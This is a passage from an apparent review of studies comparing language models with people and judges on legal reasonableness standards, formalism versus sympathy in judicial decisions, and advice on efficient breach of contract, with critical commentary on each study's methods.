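| Likelihood that a polluter will pollute again | 50% | 30% | 25 points | 10 points | 29% |
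| Length of a non-compete agreement (months) | 6 | 12 | not given | not given | 78% |

*The question asked for weeks, but the paper's text gives the medians in days.

Other answers lean the opposite way. Models usually answered that a city should charge $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park, less than people suggested. They also tolerated smaller cost overruns from builders and fewer data breaches from technology companies than people did. The answer to the polluter question is a prediction, so a low figure may be a mistake about companies rather than a bias towards them. Patel and colleagues describe the lean as a preliminary finding and say they didn't design the questions to detect it.

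They also measured how similar the models' pattern of answers to the 25 questions was to that of different groups of respondents, on a scale where 1 means the two patterns have the same shape. The models were slightly closer to respondents who were older, white, male or more educated. The widest difference was by education (0.706 for people with at least a bachelor's degree and 0.687 for the rest), and the narrowest was by gender (0.702 for men and 0.695 for women).

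These differences are small. If one simulated profile came from each side of a divide, the one from the favoured group would be closer to the models only about 53% to 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The paper reports all four differences as highly statistically significant, but the test compares thousands of simulated profiles built from the answers of about 250 people. Simulating more profiles would make the result more significant without adding evidence. The pattern appeared for all six providers, which makes it more credible.

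The human groups rarely disagreed enough on individual questions for a comparison. Respondents with more education gave higher figures for lawyers' fees, and every provider's models were closer to those figures, perhaps because both the models and these respondents had a better idea of what lawyers charge. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), the team plans further research with more chatbots and a more diverse group of people.

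### Why providers' models may converge

Patel and colleagues suggest several reasons why competing companies' models give similar answers. The companies train on overlapping text from the web, including large shared collections such as Common Crawl. Their models all use the same basic design, the transformer, and learn to predict the next piece of text. The companies then use similar methods to tune them towards answers that people like.

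*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) proposes much the same causes for a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports stronger correlations among models that share a developer or a basic architecture, as one would expect if a common origin matters. It also finds stronger correlations among more accurate models, so convergence could increase as models improve. Nobody has tested these explanations on legal standards by changing how a model is trained.

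The landlord answers suggest that tuning plays a part. If the models had only absorbed the mix of human opinion, they would answer 24 hours about half the time at temperature 1, but they gave that answer almost always. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) attributes a "majoritarian bent" both to text prediction, which favours common patterns, and to tuning on human feedback, which pulls models further towards general preferences.

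Claims about homogeneity need a human comparison, which earlier work often lacked. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tried a nearly identical prompt on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found one dominant image and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4%.

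Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may only be copying a human habit. They tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The reasonableness study has human answers for comparison, but it also recruited people online. If some participants consulted a chatbot, the real difference in spread between human and model answers is larger than the published one.

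The wording of a prompt can also affect how much answers vary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for originality made the metaphors measurably more varied, though it didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. The reasonableness study worded each question only one way, and the answers might have clustered less with another wording. Models also vary little when they decide short invented lawsuits, but models from different providers differ widely on whether to advise a client to break a contract, so models don't answer all legal questions alike.

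### Whether one number makes a rule

Patel and colleagues write that models sometimes treat a legal standard like a rule, and that landlord notice is the clearest case. The answers alone can't establish this, because the prompts included almost no circumstances to weigh. A model that answers "24 hours" to a general question might also say that a burst pipe requires no notice and that a week of building work requires several days. It would then be applying a standard, with 24 hours as a starting point.

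The researchers deliberately kept the prompts short because earlier surveys had used the same form, numerical answers are easy to compare, and laypeople probably ask chatbots short questions like these, at least at first. If a user never mentions the burst pipe, it matters little that the model would have taken it into account. However, the instructions prevented models from adding that the answer depends on the state and the reason for the visit, as a chatbot probably would in ordinary use. The experiment therefore shows each model's default figure, but little about the advice a tenant would actually receive.

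The wider spread of human answers is not always worth imitating either. Some respondents were presumably guessing, and reproducing their guesses would not make a model more useful. People also cluster on some standards. The paper gives data breaches as an example of homogeneous model answers, but at least half of the people also gave the same figure as each other on that question.

Clustering could still create something like a rule in practice. Courts accept common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, though not as conclusive proof. If most landlords and tenants get the same figure of 24 hours from a chatbot and act on it, that becomes the common practice, and a tenant who needs two days will find it harder to argue for the extra time. A shared figure would also make disputes easier to predict and settle, as rules usually do, but both effects are speculative so far.

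### Changing one fact at a time

Arbel tested whether models respond to changes in the facts as people do by repeating three published experiments with models in place of the human subjects. Each call to a model starts with no memory of earlier calls, so calls can be randomly assigned to different versions of a story, and the model can't adjust its answer to one version to fit another. In the main runs, Arbel also told the model in each call to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner with a high-school education. The project covered eight models from eight providers and nearly 10,000 decisions.

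The first experiment concerned negligence, and the second concerned consent obtained by a lie.

| Measure | People | Models playing a person |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in negligence score when 90% of people take the precaution, compared with 10% | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Increase in negligence score when the precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking | 1.11 (not significant) | 4.41 |
| Consent after a lie about reward points, from 1 to 7 | 4.72 | 2.42 |
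| Consent after a lie about what the product is, from 1 to 7 | 3.68 | 2.08 |

Legal textbooks emphasise whether a precaution was worth its cost. People judging an accident gave much more weight to whether others usually take the precaution, and so did every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel argues that the models must therefore have learned from how people talk about carelessness as well as from legal doctrine. But common practice counted for about 4.5 times as much as cost among people, and 2.2 times as much among the models. When the models weren't assigned a character, the effect of common practice was 8.50 and that of cost was 6.75, a ratio of 1.3. Ordinary users rarely assign a chatbot a character, so the judgments they get are probably closer to textbook doctrine than the main results suggest.

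In the consent experiment, a customer bought something only to earn reward points and planned to give the item to charity. The sales clerk lied either about the points or about what the item was. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more fully after that lie than after the other. Seven of the eight models also gave higher consent ratings after the lie about points. But people's average rating after that lie was above the midpoint of the scale, while the models' average was far below it. A model that ranks the two lies as people do could therefore still give the wrong answer about whether the public thinks the customer consented.

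The third experiment described a $2.99 fee that appeared only in the small print, after a flyer had promised no fees. All eight models, like people, rated the fee highest on whether it would be enforced, lower on whether the customer had agreed to it, and lowest on whether it was fair. The values of the ratings were closer to those of laypeople for five models, and closer to those of legally trained respondents for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium. A five-to-three split could easily be chance, so it is weak support for Arbel's view that models sound more like consumers than lawyers. Laypeople also tend to overestimate how binding such fees are, so a model that gives similar ratings may predict their reactions well but lead a customer to drop a good claim.

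Arbel is nonetheless optimistic, and proposes that judges and regulators use models as a "dictionary for reasonableness judgments", disclosing the model and prompt so that the other side can challenge them. The proposal is strongest where the legal standard depends on what ordinary people think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. It is weakest where a standard protects values that the majority may not share, as many constitutional tests do. How long police may track a suspect without a warrant is largely a constitutional question, so the apparent lean towards government, relative to 250 laypeople, doesn't show that the models were wrong.

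The two studies conflict less than their tone suggests. Arbel concedes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters. The results compare average judgments and include little evidence on whether simulated people disagree as much as real ones. Mistral Medium came closest to people's judgments in the negligence experiment and Grok 4 Fast in the consent experiment, so a judge who wanted a model to stand in for the public would have to check which one fits best for each kind of question.

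## Following the rule or doing justice in the case

Judges sometimes depart from a legal rule when applying it would be harsh. Models seem to do so less often, and lawyers disagree about whether that would make them better or worse judges. Formalism means deciding by the legal rule alone, regardless of sympathy or the fairness of the result. Legal realism holds that morality, policy and personal reactions also shape what judges decide, whatever their written opinions say. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran took two experiments that had been run on US federal judges and repeated them on models.

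### An appeal against a war-crimes conviction

The first experiment draws on the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, who supported the main Serb force in the war of the 1990s. The International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia convicted him of aiding and abetting crimes against Muslim civilians. Its appeals judges overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he "specifically directed" his support towards those crimes. Competent judges have disagreed on whether the law requires this. The tribunal's appeals judges required specific direction in a 2004 decision but not in one from 2014.

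Spamann and Klöhn, who designed the original experiment, asked 31 federal judges to each decide one of four versions of this appeal, in a 2 by 2 design that varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received the 2014 precedent, which supports the conviction, and the others received the 2004 precedent, which supports reversing it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. A formalist judge's decision should change with the precedent, while the decision of a judge swayed by sympathy should change with the defendant.

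In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide each version 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences published in the paper. It includes 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn tested later.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
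| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The students showed the same pattern, whereas the judges favoured the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent no significant weight. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, like the students.

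The contrast between the judges and GPT-4o depends mostly on the first row, the only one in which the difference was significant. The published figures imply that only ten judges decided that version and six of them reversed. The judges also upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him than when it didn't. Neither formalism nor sympathy predicts that, and with groups this small it may be chance.

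"Formalist" also doesn't fit GPT-4o's answers in the last two rows very well. When the precedent pointed to reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction about three times out of four. That wasn't necessarily an error, because the court could consider the precedent but didn't have to follow it. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding convictions, perhaps because appeals courts usually affirm and the training text reflects this. The students reversed more often than GPT-4o.

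GPT-4o was unstable on those versions too. Posner and Saran gave each run a seed, a number that should make a model's random choices repeatable. When they reran the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed. If the seeds had no effect, the agreement formula predicts about 20 changes, nearly all in the two versions where the precedent favoured reversal.

GPT-4o's written reasons were not very similar to the students'. It cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for judges and 63% for students. It never discussed the policy consequences of a decision, while 63% of students and 16% of judges did. None of the explanations mentioned sympathy, including those by judges who were apparently influenced by it.

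Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, it acknowledged Horvat's work for reconciliation but called it irrelevant. They also had it read a thought experiment in which five fictional judges hold different legal philosophies. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction, but when told to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When applying legal realism, it argued that the existing law was good policy.

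The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers under only one prompt, which asked it, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. As the paper describes the effect, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. This is the reverse of what the judges did, yet the paper treats it as bringing GPT-4o closer to them. Newer models may be easier to steer, given how much a profile of a dissenting justice changed the answers of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in the Supreme Court cases described earlier.

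### The same appeal before other providers' models

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, at two or more temperature settings. They did not test Claude. Each distance below is the gap between how often a model upheld the conviction and how often the human group did, averaged across the four versions.

| Model | Provider | Distance from judges (points) | Distance from students (points) | Favoured the sympathetic defendant? |
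|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 19–21 | 9–12 | No |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 25–31 | 9 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 7–25 | 29–35 | At one setting |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 51–54 | 28–31 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 50 | 23 | No, and the opposite at one setting |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 58–60 | 33 | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 31–34 | 21–24 | Yes |

Every model except GPT-4.1 was closer to the students than to the judges, and the paper therefore calls its result robust. But Gemini 3 Pro was not very close to either. A model that followed the precedent in every run would be 58 points from the judges and about 35 from the students, and Gemini 3 Pro's distances are almost exactly the same. It must have reversed nearly every time the precedent supported reversal, while GPT-4o reversed only about a quarter of the time, and instability can't explain a gap that wide. A defendant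 with that precedent on his side would almost certainly win before Gemini 3 Pro and probably lose before GPT-4o.

The trial judgments ran to about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash also received summaries, but its answers were almost as far from the judges' as those of Google's larger models, which read the full text. So the summaries alone don't seem to explain the difference between Google's and OpenAI's models.

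Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have ignored sympathy because summarising removed the subtle hints about the defendant's character. But they also report that those hints appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o read in full.

### A car crash and a cap on damages

*Silicon Formalism* uses a dispute more typical of a judge's work than the war-crimes appeal. It repeats an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann had 61 federal judges decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Gary Rodgers was driving when a crash severely injured his friend Beatrice Parker. A court valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. She will receive all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which caps such damages.

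The experiment varies three things, making eight versions:

- The court sits in Wyoming or in South Dakota.
- The accident happened in Kansas while both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either Parker or Rodgers is the more sympathetic party (a paramedic, for instance, rather than a drug dealer).

Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard instead, and its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann counted an answer as correct in South Dakota if it chose the law of the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident.

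| Decision-maker | Provider | Correct | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 100% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 92% | More often correct under the rule |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 90% | More often correct under the rule; avoided the cap |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 79% | Varied with the place of the accident |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 75% | More often correct under the rule; avoided the cap |
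| 61 judges | | 52% | Perhaps avoided the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 50% | Always chose the state where both friends lived |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 50% | Avoided the cap |

No decision-maker, including the judges, significantly favoured the sympathetic party, so the sympathy found in the war-crimes appeal did not reappear. GPT-5 scored 100% over 200 runs at temperature 1, and its score did not change when the researchers told it that it was taking part in an experiment. The comparison again did not include Claude.

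GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the same test in both states, whatever the local law required. It wasn't guessing, since it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. GPT-5, from the same company, always followed each state's law. Two models from one provider can therefore differ as much as models from competing providers.

The paper attributes high scores mainly to reasoning, the step-by-step working that newer models do before they answer. That explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, beat two models that the paper classes as reasoning models. The two papers also disagree about whether Llama 4 Scout is a reasoning model.

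The judges' 52% is a little unfair to them. According to the published counts, 48 of the 61 judges decided a South Dakota version, while the models decided equal numbers of South Dakota and Wyoming versions. In South Dakota, 22 of the 48 judges (46%) gave the expected answer, compared with 10 of 13 (77%) in Wyoming. If the two states counted equally, the judges would score about 61%.

### Whether the car-crash question was contested

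The Wyoming rule says to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Two judges still avoided the Kansas cap by invoking an exception for public policy.

*Silicon Formalism* notes that South Dakota is different. Its standard comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law, which tells courts to consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties lived, and where their relationship was centred. A comment adds that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship when damages are at issue. The South Dakota Supreme Court had applied the law of the shared home state in two cases. In the experiment's briefs, the party opposing that law argues that those cases were different because the wrongdoing or the injury in them was spread over several states. A Hawaii court had applied Hawaii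 law to a New York couple's accident in Hawaii. Posner and Saran doubt that a South Dakota judge who applies the law of the place of the accident is necessarily wrong.

If they are right, half of GPT-5's perfect score shows only that it always took the better-supported side of an arguable question. Gemini 3 Pro also took that side every time, while more than half of the judges took the other. The models were also nearly unanimous in answering 24 hours for a landlord's notice, so anyone who turns to another provider's model for a second view may not get one.

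Some of the judges on the other side had not weighed the arguments. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the two friends lived in different states. They did by the time of the lawsuit, because Rodgers had moved, but the test depends on where they lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of the 21 decisions where it departed from the expected answer.

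All 21 of GPT-4o's departures came when the standard pointed towards the cap. Assuming it had as many runs as GPT-5, it imposed the cap in only 29 of 50, an almost even split on the hardest version despite its overall score of 90%. Among the judges, 6 of 23 imposed the cap in that version, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 always did. It is the only version in which a court could both save Parker $500,000 and claim to be following the law.

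Posner and Saran suggest that many of the judges were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman. Overall, the judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the expected answer required it in 46%. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under the standard and 8 under the rule, as one would expect if standards leave more room for fairness. But the 8-point shortfall amounts to one judge, and none of these differences is statistically significant. In seven of its 21 departures, GPT-4o mentioned that Nebraska had no cap, which none of the judges who made the same choice did.

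### Telling a model to be just

In both of their experiments, Posner and Saran inferred a model's attitude from its decisions. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested it more directly by instructing models either to follow the law or to decide according to justice. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this study does include an Anthropic model. Their six experiments used short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a fair result, and produced about 50,000 decisions. Laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, also decided the cases.

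Unlike people, who balanced law and justice, the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, both in their decisions and in their reasons, and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice. A tenant who asks whether an eviction is lawful and one who asks whether it is just might therefore get opposite answers from the same model, and neither answer would give much weight to the other concern. This is prompt sensitivity, but it is more defensible than most because the two instructions mean different things.

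Katz and Zamir describe this pattern for the three models together, and their abstract gives no figures for each model. The finding is therefore evidence that the major providers' models share a tendency towards formalism, but it doesn't show which of them is the most rigid.

Asking for reasons had little effect on the models. Katz and Zamir explain in an earlier paper, *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, that having to write reasons should make judges deliberate more and keep closer to legal norms. A model that already follows the rule almost without exception can't follow it much more closely. Supplying precedents also made little difference, which seems to contradict the war-crimes experiment. The most likely explanation is that the precedent in that experiment determined what the law was, while a precedent that confirms a clear rule gives a model no new information.

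Two other prompts, asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what judges would do, did make them somewhat less formalistic. Neither had made GPT-4o more sympathetic in Posner and Saran's appeal. Even with these prompts, the models remained far more rigid than people, and their decisions varied much less.

A related experiment suggests that models may treat the strict legal answer as the fair one. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, reports that people sometimes give up contractual rights, or share a loss, when the other side faces real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as right both legally and morally.

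### Fidelity to law or a failure of judgment

On one reading, judges owe the parties formalism, because the parties' rights should not depend on how likeable they are or which judge they get. Human departures from the law are also often mistakes, like the confusion over where Rodgers lived. In the war-crimes appeal, three of the 31 judges voted to reverse after giving reasons for upholding the conviction. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in this way, although the judges, unlike GPT-4o, had only an hour.

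Departing from the law can also lead to harsher outcomes. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model, much simpler than a language model, predicted this better than the judges. Using it could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them departed from the law by also considering how serious the charge was.

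On the other reading, formalism is a failure of judgment. Legislators can't foresee every case, and judges keep the law tolerable by softening rules when they would produce results few people would accept, as with the damages cap. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down its state's cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. The Kansas court relied on the right to a jury trial, but the judges who had resisted the cap in the experiment were evidently not alone in their unease. GPT-5, acting as a judge, would have kept applying the cap until someone changed the law.

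Posner and Saran lean towards this second reading, and their main argument is the resemblance to law students. If GPT-4o is a better judge than the professionals because it follows precedent, then so are the students, which they think absurd. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

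The argument is weaker than it seems. Students may lack the experience to run a trial or assess a witness and still be right to ignore a general's later remorse when deciding whether he aided a crime. Experience could teach judges when to depart from a rule, but it could also teach them that they can do so unnoticed. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because the judges never mentioned sympathy in their reasons.

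That silence may also help to explain the models' behaviour. Models learn from judges' opinions, which give legal reasons even when something else influenced the decision. Posner and Saran call this the "official story" of law and suggest that models have learned to imitate it. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 4 Scout was trained on much the same kind of text and still favoured the sympathetic defendant and avoided the cap. Companies also train their models to behave in particular ways, and nobody has tested how much of the formalism comes from that training.

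In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object on political grounds to deciding cases by language model, even if the model decided every case well. They argue that the practice is illegitimate because it cuts off the possibility of human discretion, which they think matters because someone has to take responsibility for what the law is. Posner made a similar point in his lecture about very close cases, where he wants a person to "flip the coin so we can argue about it."

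Posner and Saran would allow AI to decide some low-stakes disputes in which a rule applies mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. Someone would first have to identify those disputes, and the opinion a model writes may not reliably show which they are. In the South Dakota opinion that *Silicon Formalism* prints, GPT-5 dismisses the contrary Hawaii case in one clause, as "distinguishable and not controlling", and applies the law of the parties' shared home state as if the standard allowed no other result.

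## Advice on whether to break a contract

Judges decide what a party owes after breaking a contract, but a client may first ask whether to break one when doing so would be profitable. The law usually determines what the client would owe and leaves the choice to them, so two models can agree completely about the law and still give opposite advice.

*Demand for Breach* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) gives an example. A seller has agreed to sell a widget for $100, and the buyer could get a substitute for $110. A second buyer then offers the seller $111. If she accepts, she will owe the first buyer $10 in expectation damages, the sum that leaves him as well off as if she had kept the contract. He can then buy the substitute at a net cost of $100. After paying damages, the seller has $101 instead of $100, and the widget goes to someone willing to pay more for it. Economists call this an efficient breach,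 because some people gain and nobody loses.

If *p* is the contract price, *c* the cost of the substitute and *n* the new offer, breaking the contract pays when

*n* − (*c* − *p*) > *p*, or simply *n* > *c*

The seller should break the contract for any offer above $110, regardless of the contract price. If that price is $100, an offer of $109 would leave her with only $99 after paying damages, so she should keep the contract.

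The result depends on how the law measures damages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* explains that contract remedies aim to deliver the promised gain, not just restore the position before the deal. The result also depends on ignoring lawyers' fees, lost goodwill and the chance that a court miscalculates damages. Avery Katz's *Virtue Ethics and Efficient Breach* calls efficient breach probably the most influential idea in the economic analysis of contract law, and certainly the most controversial.

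### An option or a promise

The controversy is over what the seller promised. In 1897 the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the duty to keep a contract as no more than "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Richard Posner's *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker* (2009) develops this into a theory of contracts as options, in which the seller promised either to deliver the widget or to pay for not delivering it. Under this theory, she can do either without blame, even if her only motive is a better offer. (Posner, a former federal appeals judge, is the father of Eric Posner, who ran the experiments on AI judges.)

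Posner also opposes a general right to specific performance, a court order to carry out the contract. With such a right, the first buyer could block the sale to the second until the seller paid him to release her. Because each could deal only with the other, they would haggle over how to divide the gain. In the widget example the whole gain is $1, and a single phone call between lawyers would cost at least that much.

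In *Could Breach of Contract Be Immoral?*, Shiffrin (2009) argues that a commitment to perform creates a moral duty to perform, unless the parties say otherwise. On this view, the duty goes beyond providing the remedy a court would award. A seller who breaks the deal for profit makes a decision that belonged to the buyer, and money alone can't make up for that. Shiffrin doesn't claim that every deliberate breach is immoral, or that courts should punish every immoral breach.

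Shavell (2009) takes a position between the two. He accepts that breaking a promise can be wrong but points out that most contracts are incomplete, because they don't cover everything that might happen. Suppose A agrees to clear B's snow for $150, a job worth $200 to B, but a thief takes A's shovel and renting equipment in the storm would cost $500. Shavell argues that they would have let A pay damages instead if they had discussed this beforehand, and that A therefore breaks no promise by leaving the snow. Shiffrin replies that Shavell doesn't explain why he assumes the parties would have built some parts of the background law into their agreement but not others.

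Having your shovel stolen seems a better excuse for breaking a contract to shovel snow than getting a better offer. Posner sees no difference, because turning down $111 is as real a cost as renting a snow blower. Much of the dispute depends on whether he is right.

### Identical facts, opposite advice

In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to advise whether to break a contract, and collected 158,388 decisions. In each scenario, a more profitable opportunity arises after someone has signed a contract, and damages would fully compensate the other party.

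The models' advice differed more than in any other experiment described so far. The figures below come from Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, an essay that summarises the study and shares its main title. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Advised breach | Change with a liquidated-damages clause | Change when told to act as the client's attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
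| GPT-5 | 100% | not given | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | +19.3 | −21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | +18.1 | +24.4 |

Every model calculated that breach becomes profitable at about $2,001, presumably one dollar above the break-even point, so arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. Variation between runs doesn't explain it either. By the agreement formula, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 would differ at most 7.5% of the time, and two runs of GPT-5 would never differ, but a run of one would contradict a run of the other 96% of the time. This is cross-provider divergence in the strict sense, even though nearly all of these companies' models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord.

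Gemini's average of 71.3% is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether a client who asked again would get the same advice, which the client would want to know. Gemini might have advised breach whenever the profit was large enough, or its advice might have varied on every scenario, in which case two identical calls would conflict about 41% of the time.

A liquidated-damages clause sets in advance how much a party must pay for breaking the contract. Models advised breach 8.9 percentage points more often, on average, when the contract had one. Rizner and Krzus were following up Wilkinson-Ryan's *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (2010), which asked people for the lowest profit that would tempt them to break an imaginary contract. People would break the contract for less profit when it stated the damages than when it left them to "the law of contracts". Wilkinson-Ryan suggests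 that the clause makes clear what each side expects, so a party can pay and leave without seeming to go back on the deal.

The models shifted in the same direction, but unevenly. GPT-5 was already at 100%, so it couldn't rise. If the average weights each model equally and GPT-5 stayed there, the two models missing from the table rose by only three or four points each. Most of the effect therefore came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

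Telling the models to act as the client's attorney moved Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in opposite directions. If the changes apply to the rates in the table, Claude would advise breach 28% of the time as an attorney, and Gemini 50%. The gap between them would shrink by two thirds, from 67 points to 22. GPT-5 would still be 72 points above Claude, a gap one quarter smaller than without the instruction.

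### Whether the advice amounts to a philosophy

Rizner and Krzus conclude that choosing a model is "inevitably a normative choice" between philosophies of contract law. In his essay, Rizner calls some models Holmesian and others promissory moralists. The results show that the choice of model changed the advice, but they are much weaker evidence about why it did.

Because the models were asked for advice, their answers may not show a disagreement about the law. Holmes separated law from morality to explain clearly what the law requires, and he did not mean to recommend breaking promises. A lawyer could agree with him entirely and still tell a client to deliver the widget. Shiffrin could likewise accept that a court would award only $10. Claude Opus 4.1 may have agreed with GPT-5 about the law but disagreed about what a decent or sensible person should do.

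Prudence could also explain why a model rarely recommends breaking a contract. Wilkinson-Ryan cites research showing that expectation damages often fall short of the real loss and that people resent a breach even when the money covers it. A cautious adviser might expect an angry customer, a lawsuit and a bad reputation, and recommend keeping the contract on commercial grounds alone. Rizner says only that the differences between models "may" reflect norms built into them. Researchers could test this by telling the models that the damages are certain, that nobody will sue and that the parties will never meet again. These assurances should change a cautious adviser's recommendation much more than a moralist's.

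If a contract is always an option to perform or pay damages, as Holmes held, adding a liquidated-damages clause shouldn't change a model's advice as long as the amount is the same. Shiffrin lets the parties agree that paying is an acceptable alternative, so a model that follows her can change its advice when the contract has such a clause. Claude's 18-point rise is therefore compatible with moralism, and Gemini's similar rise is evidence against calling it purely Holmesian. But the clause also removes doubt about what the client will have to pay, so it would reassure a cautious adviser too.

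The effect of the attorney instruction is harder to reconcile with a settled philosophy, because the instruction gives the model a role without changing what the client promised. The role may have led Claude to put the client's profit first and Gemini to be careful, both of which lawyers do. Whatever the reason, a label that fits a model's answers under one prompt may not fit them under another.

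Another useful test would be to replace the better offer with a stolen shovel, at the same cost to the client. If a model advised against breach in both cases, that would suggest an objection to any failure to perform. If it advised against breach only in the case of the better offer, that would suggest an objection to breaking a promise for gain, which is closer to what Shiffrin and Posner disagree about.

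### What people do for more money

In a 2014 laboratory game by Wilkinson-Ryan, people divided on a similar choice with real money at stake. One player gave up a small sum in return for the other's promise to split a $12 pot evenly. The second player could then spend $10 of the pot on a different task that paid between $11 and $30, leaving the first player $2 instead of the promised $6.

In the game, 18.6% of players would break the deal for any profit, and 27.9% refused even at the highest payout. The rest, just over half, would break it only if the payout was high enough. Wilkinson-Ryan designed the game so that breaking the deal left the partner worse off, because in a game played for cash, paying full compensation would have been the same as keeping the promise. Her players therefore had more reason to refuse than the models did, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

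Still, the middle group shows that most people don't follow either philosophy all the way. In earlier questionnaires, the most common answer was a price well above the break-even point but less than ten times as high. A model's overall rate of advising breach doesn't show whether it has such a threshold. Claude Opus 4.1 might advise against breach at any price, or its threshold might be $5,000 where GPT-5's is $2,001. Plotting each model's advice against the size of the profit would show which, and would give clients a better idea of their adviser.

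### Other contracts and other countries

The large number of decisions makes the percentages precise for the scenarios tested, but they are weak evidence about other contracts. All the scenarios are versions of one dilemma in which the damages are known and the other party loses nothing, conditions that real clients seldom face.

Posner discusses a case in which even the measure of damages is open to argument. A farmer agrees to sell seeds to a wholesaler for $100, the market price doubles, and the farmer sells them to someone else for $200. The wholesaler's contract with his own customer lets him cancel without paying and renegotiate, so he keeps his usual profit. If the wholesaler can claim only his actual loss, the farmer owes nothing and gains $100. Most courts would instead award the wholesaler the $100 difference between the market price and the contract price, which wipes out the farmer's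 gain. An adviser who assumes that damages are limited to actual loss will recommend a breach that gains the farmer nothing and exposes him to a lawsuit.

The country also matters. Posner notes that civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, give the disappointed party a right to specific performance, although scholars dispute how much difference this makes in practice. A client there may not be free to pay damages instead of performing the contract. The study doesn't show whether GPT-5 would still advise such a client to breach.

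### Newer models and their own promises

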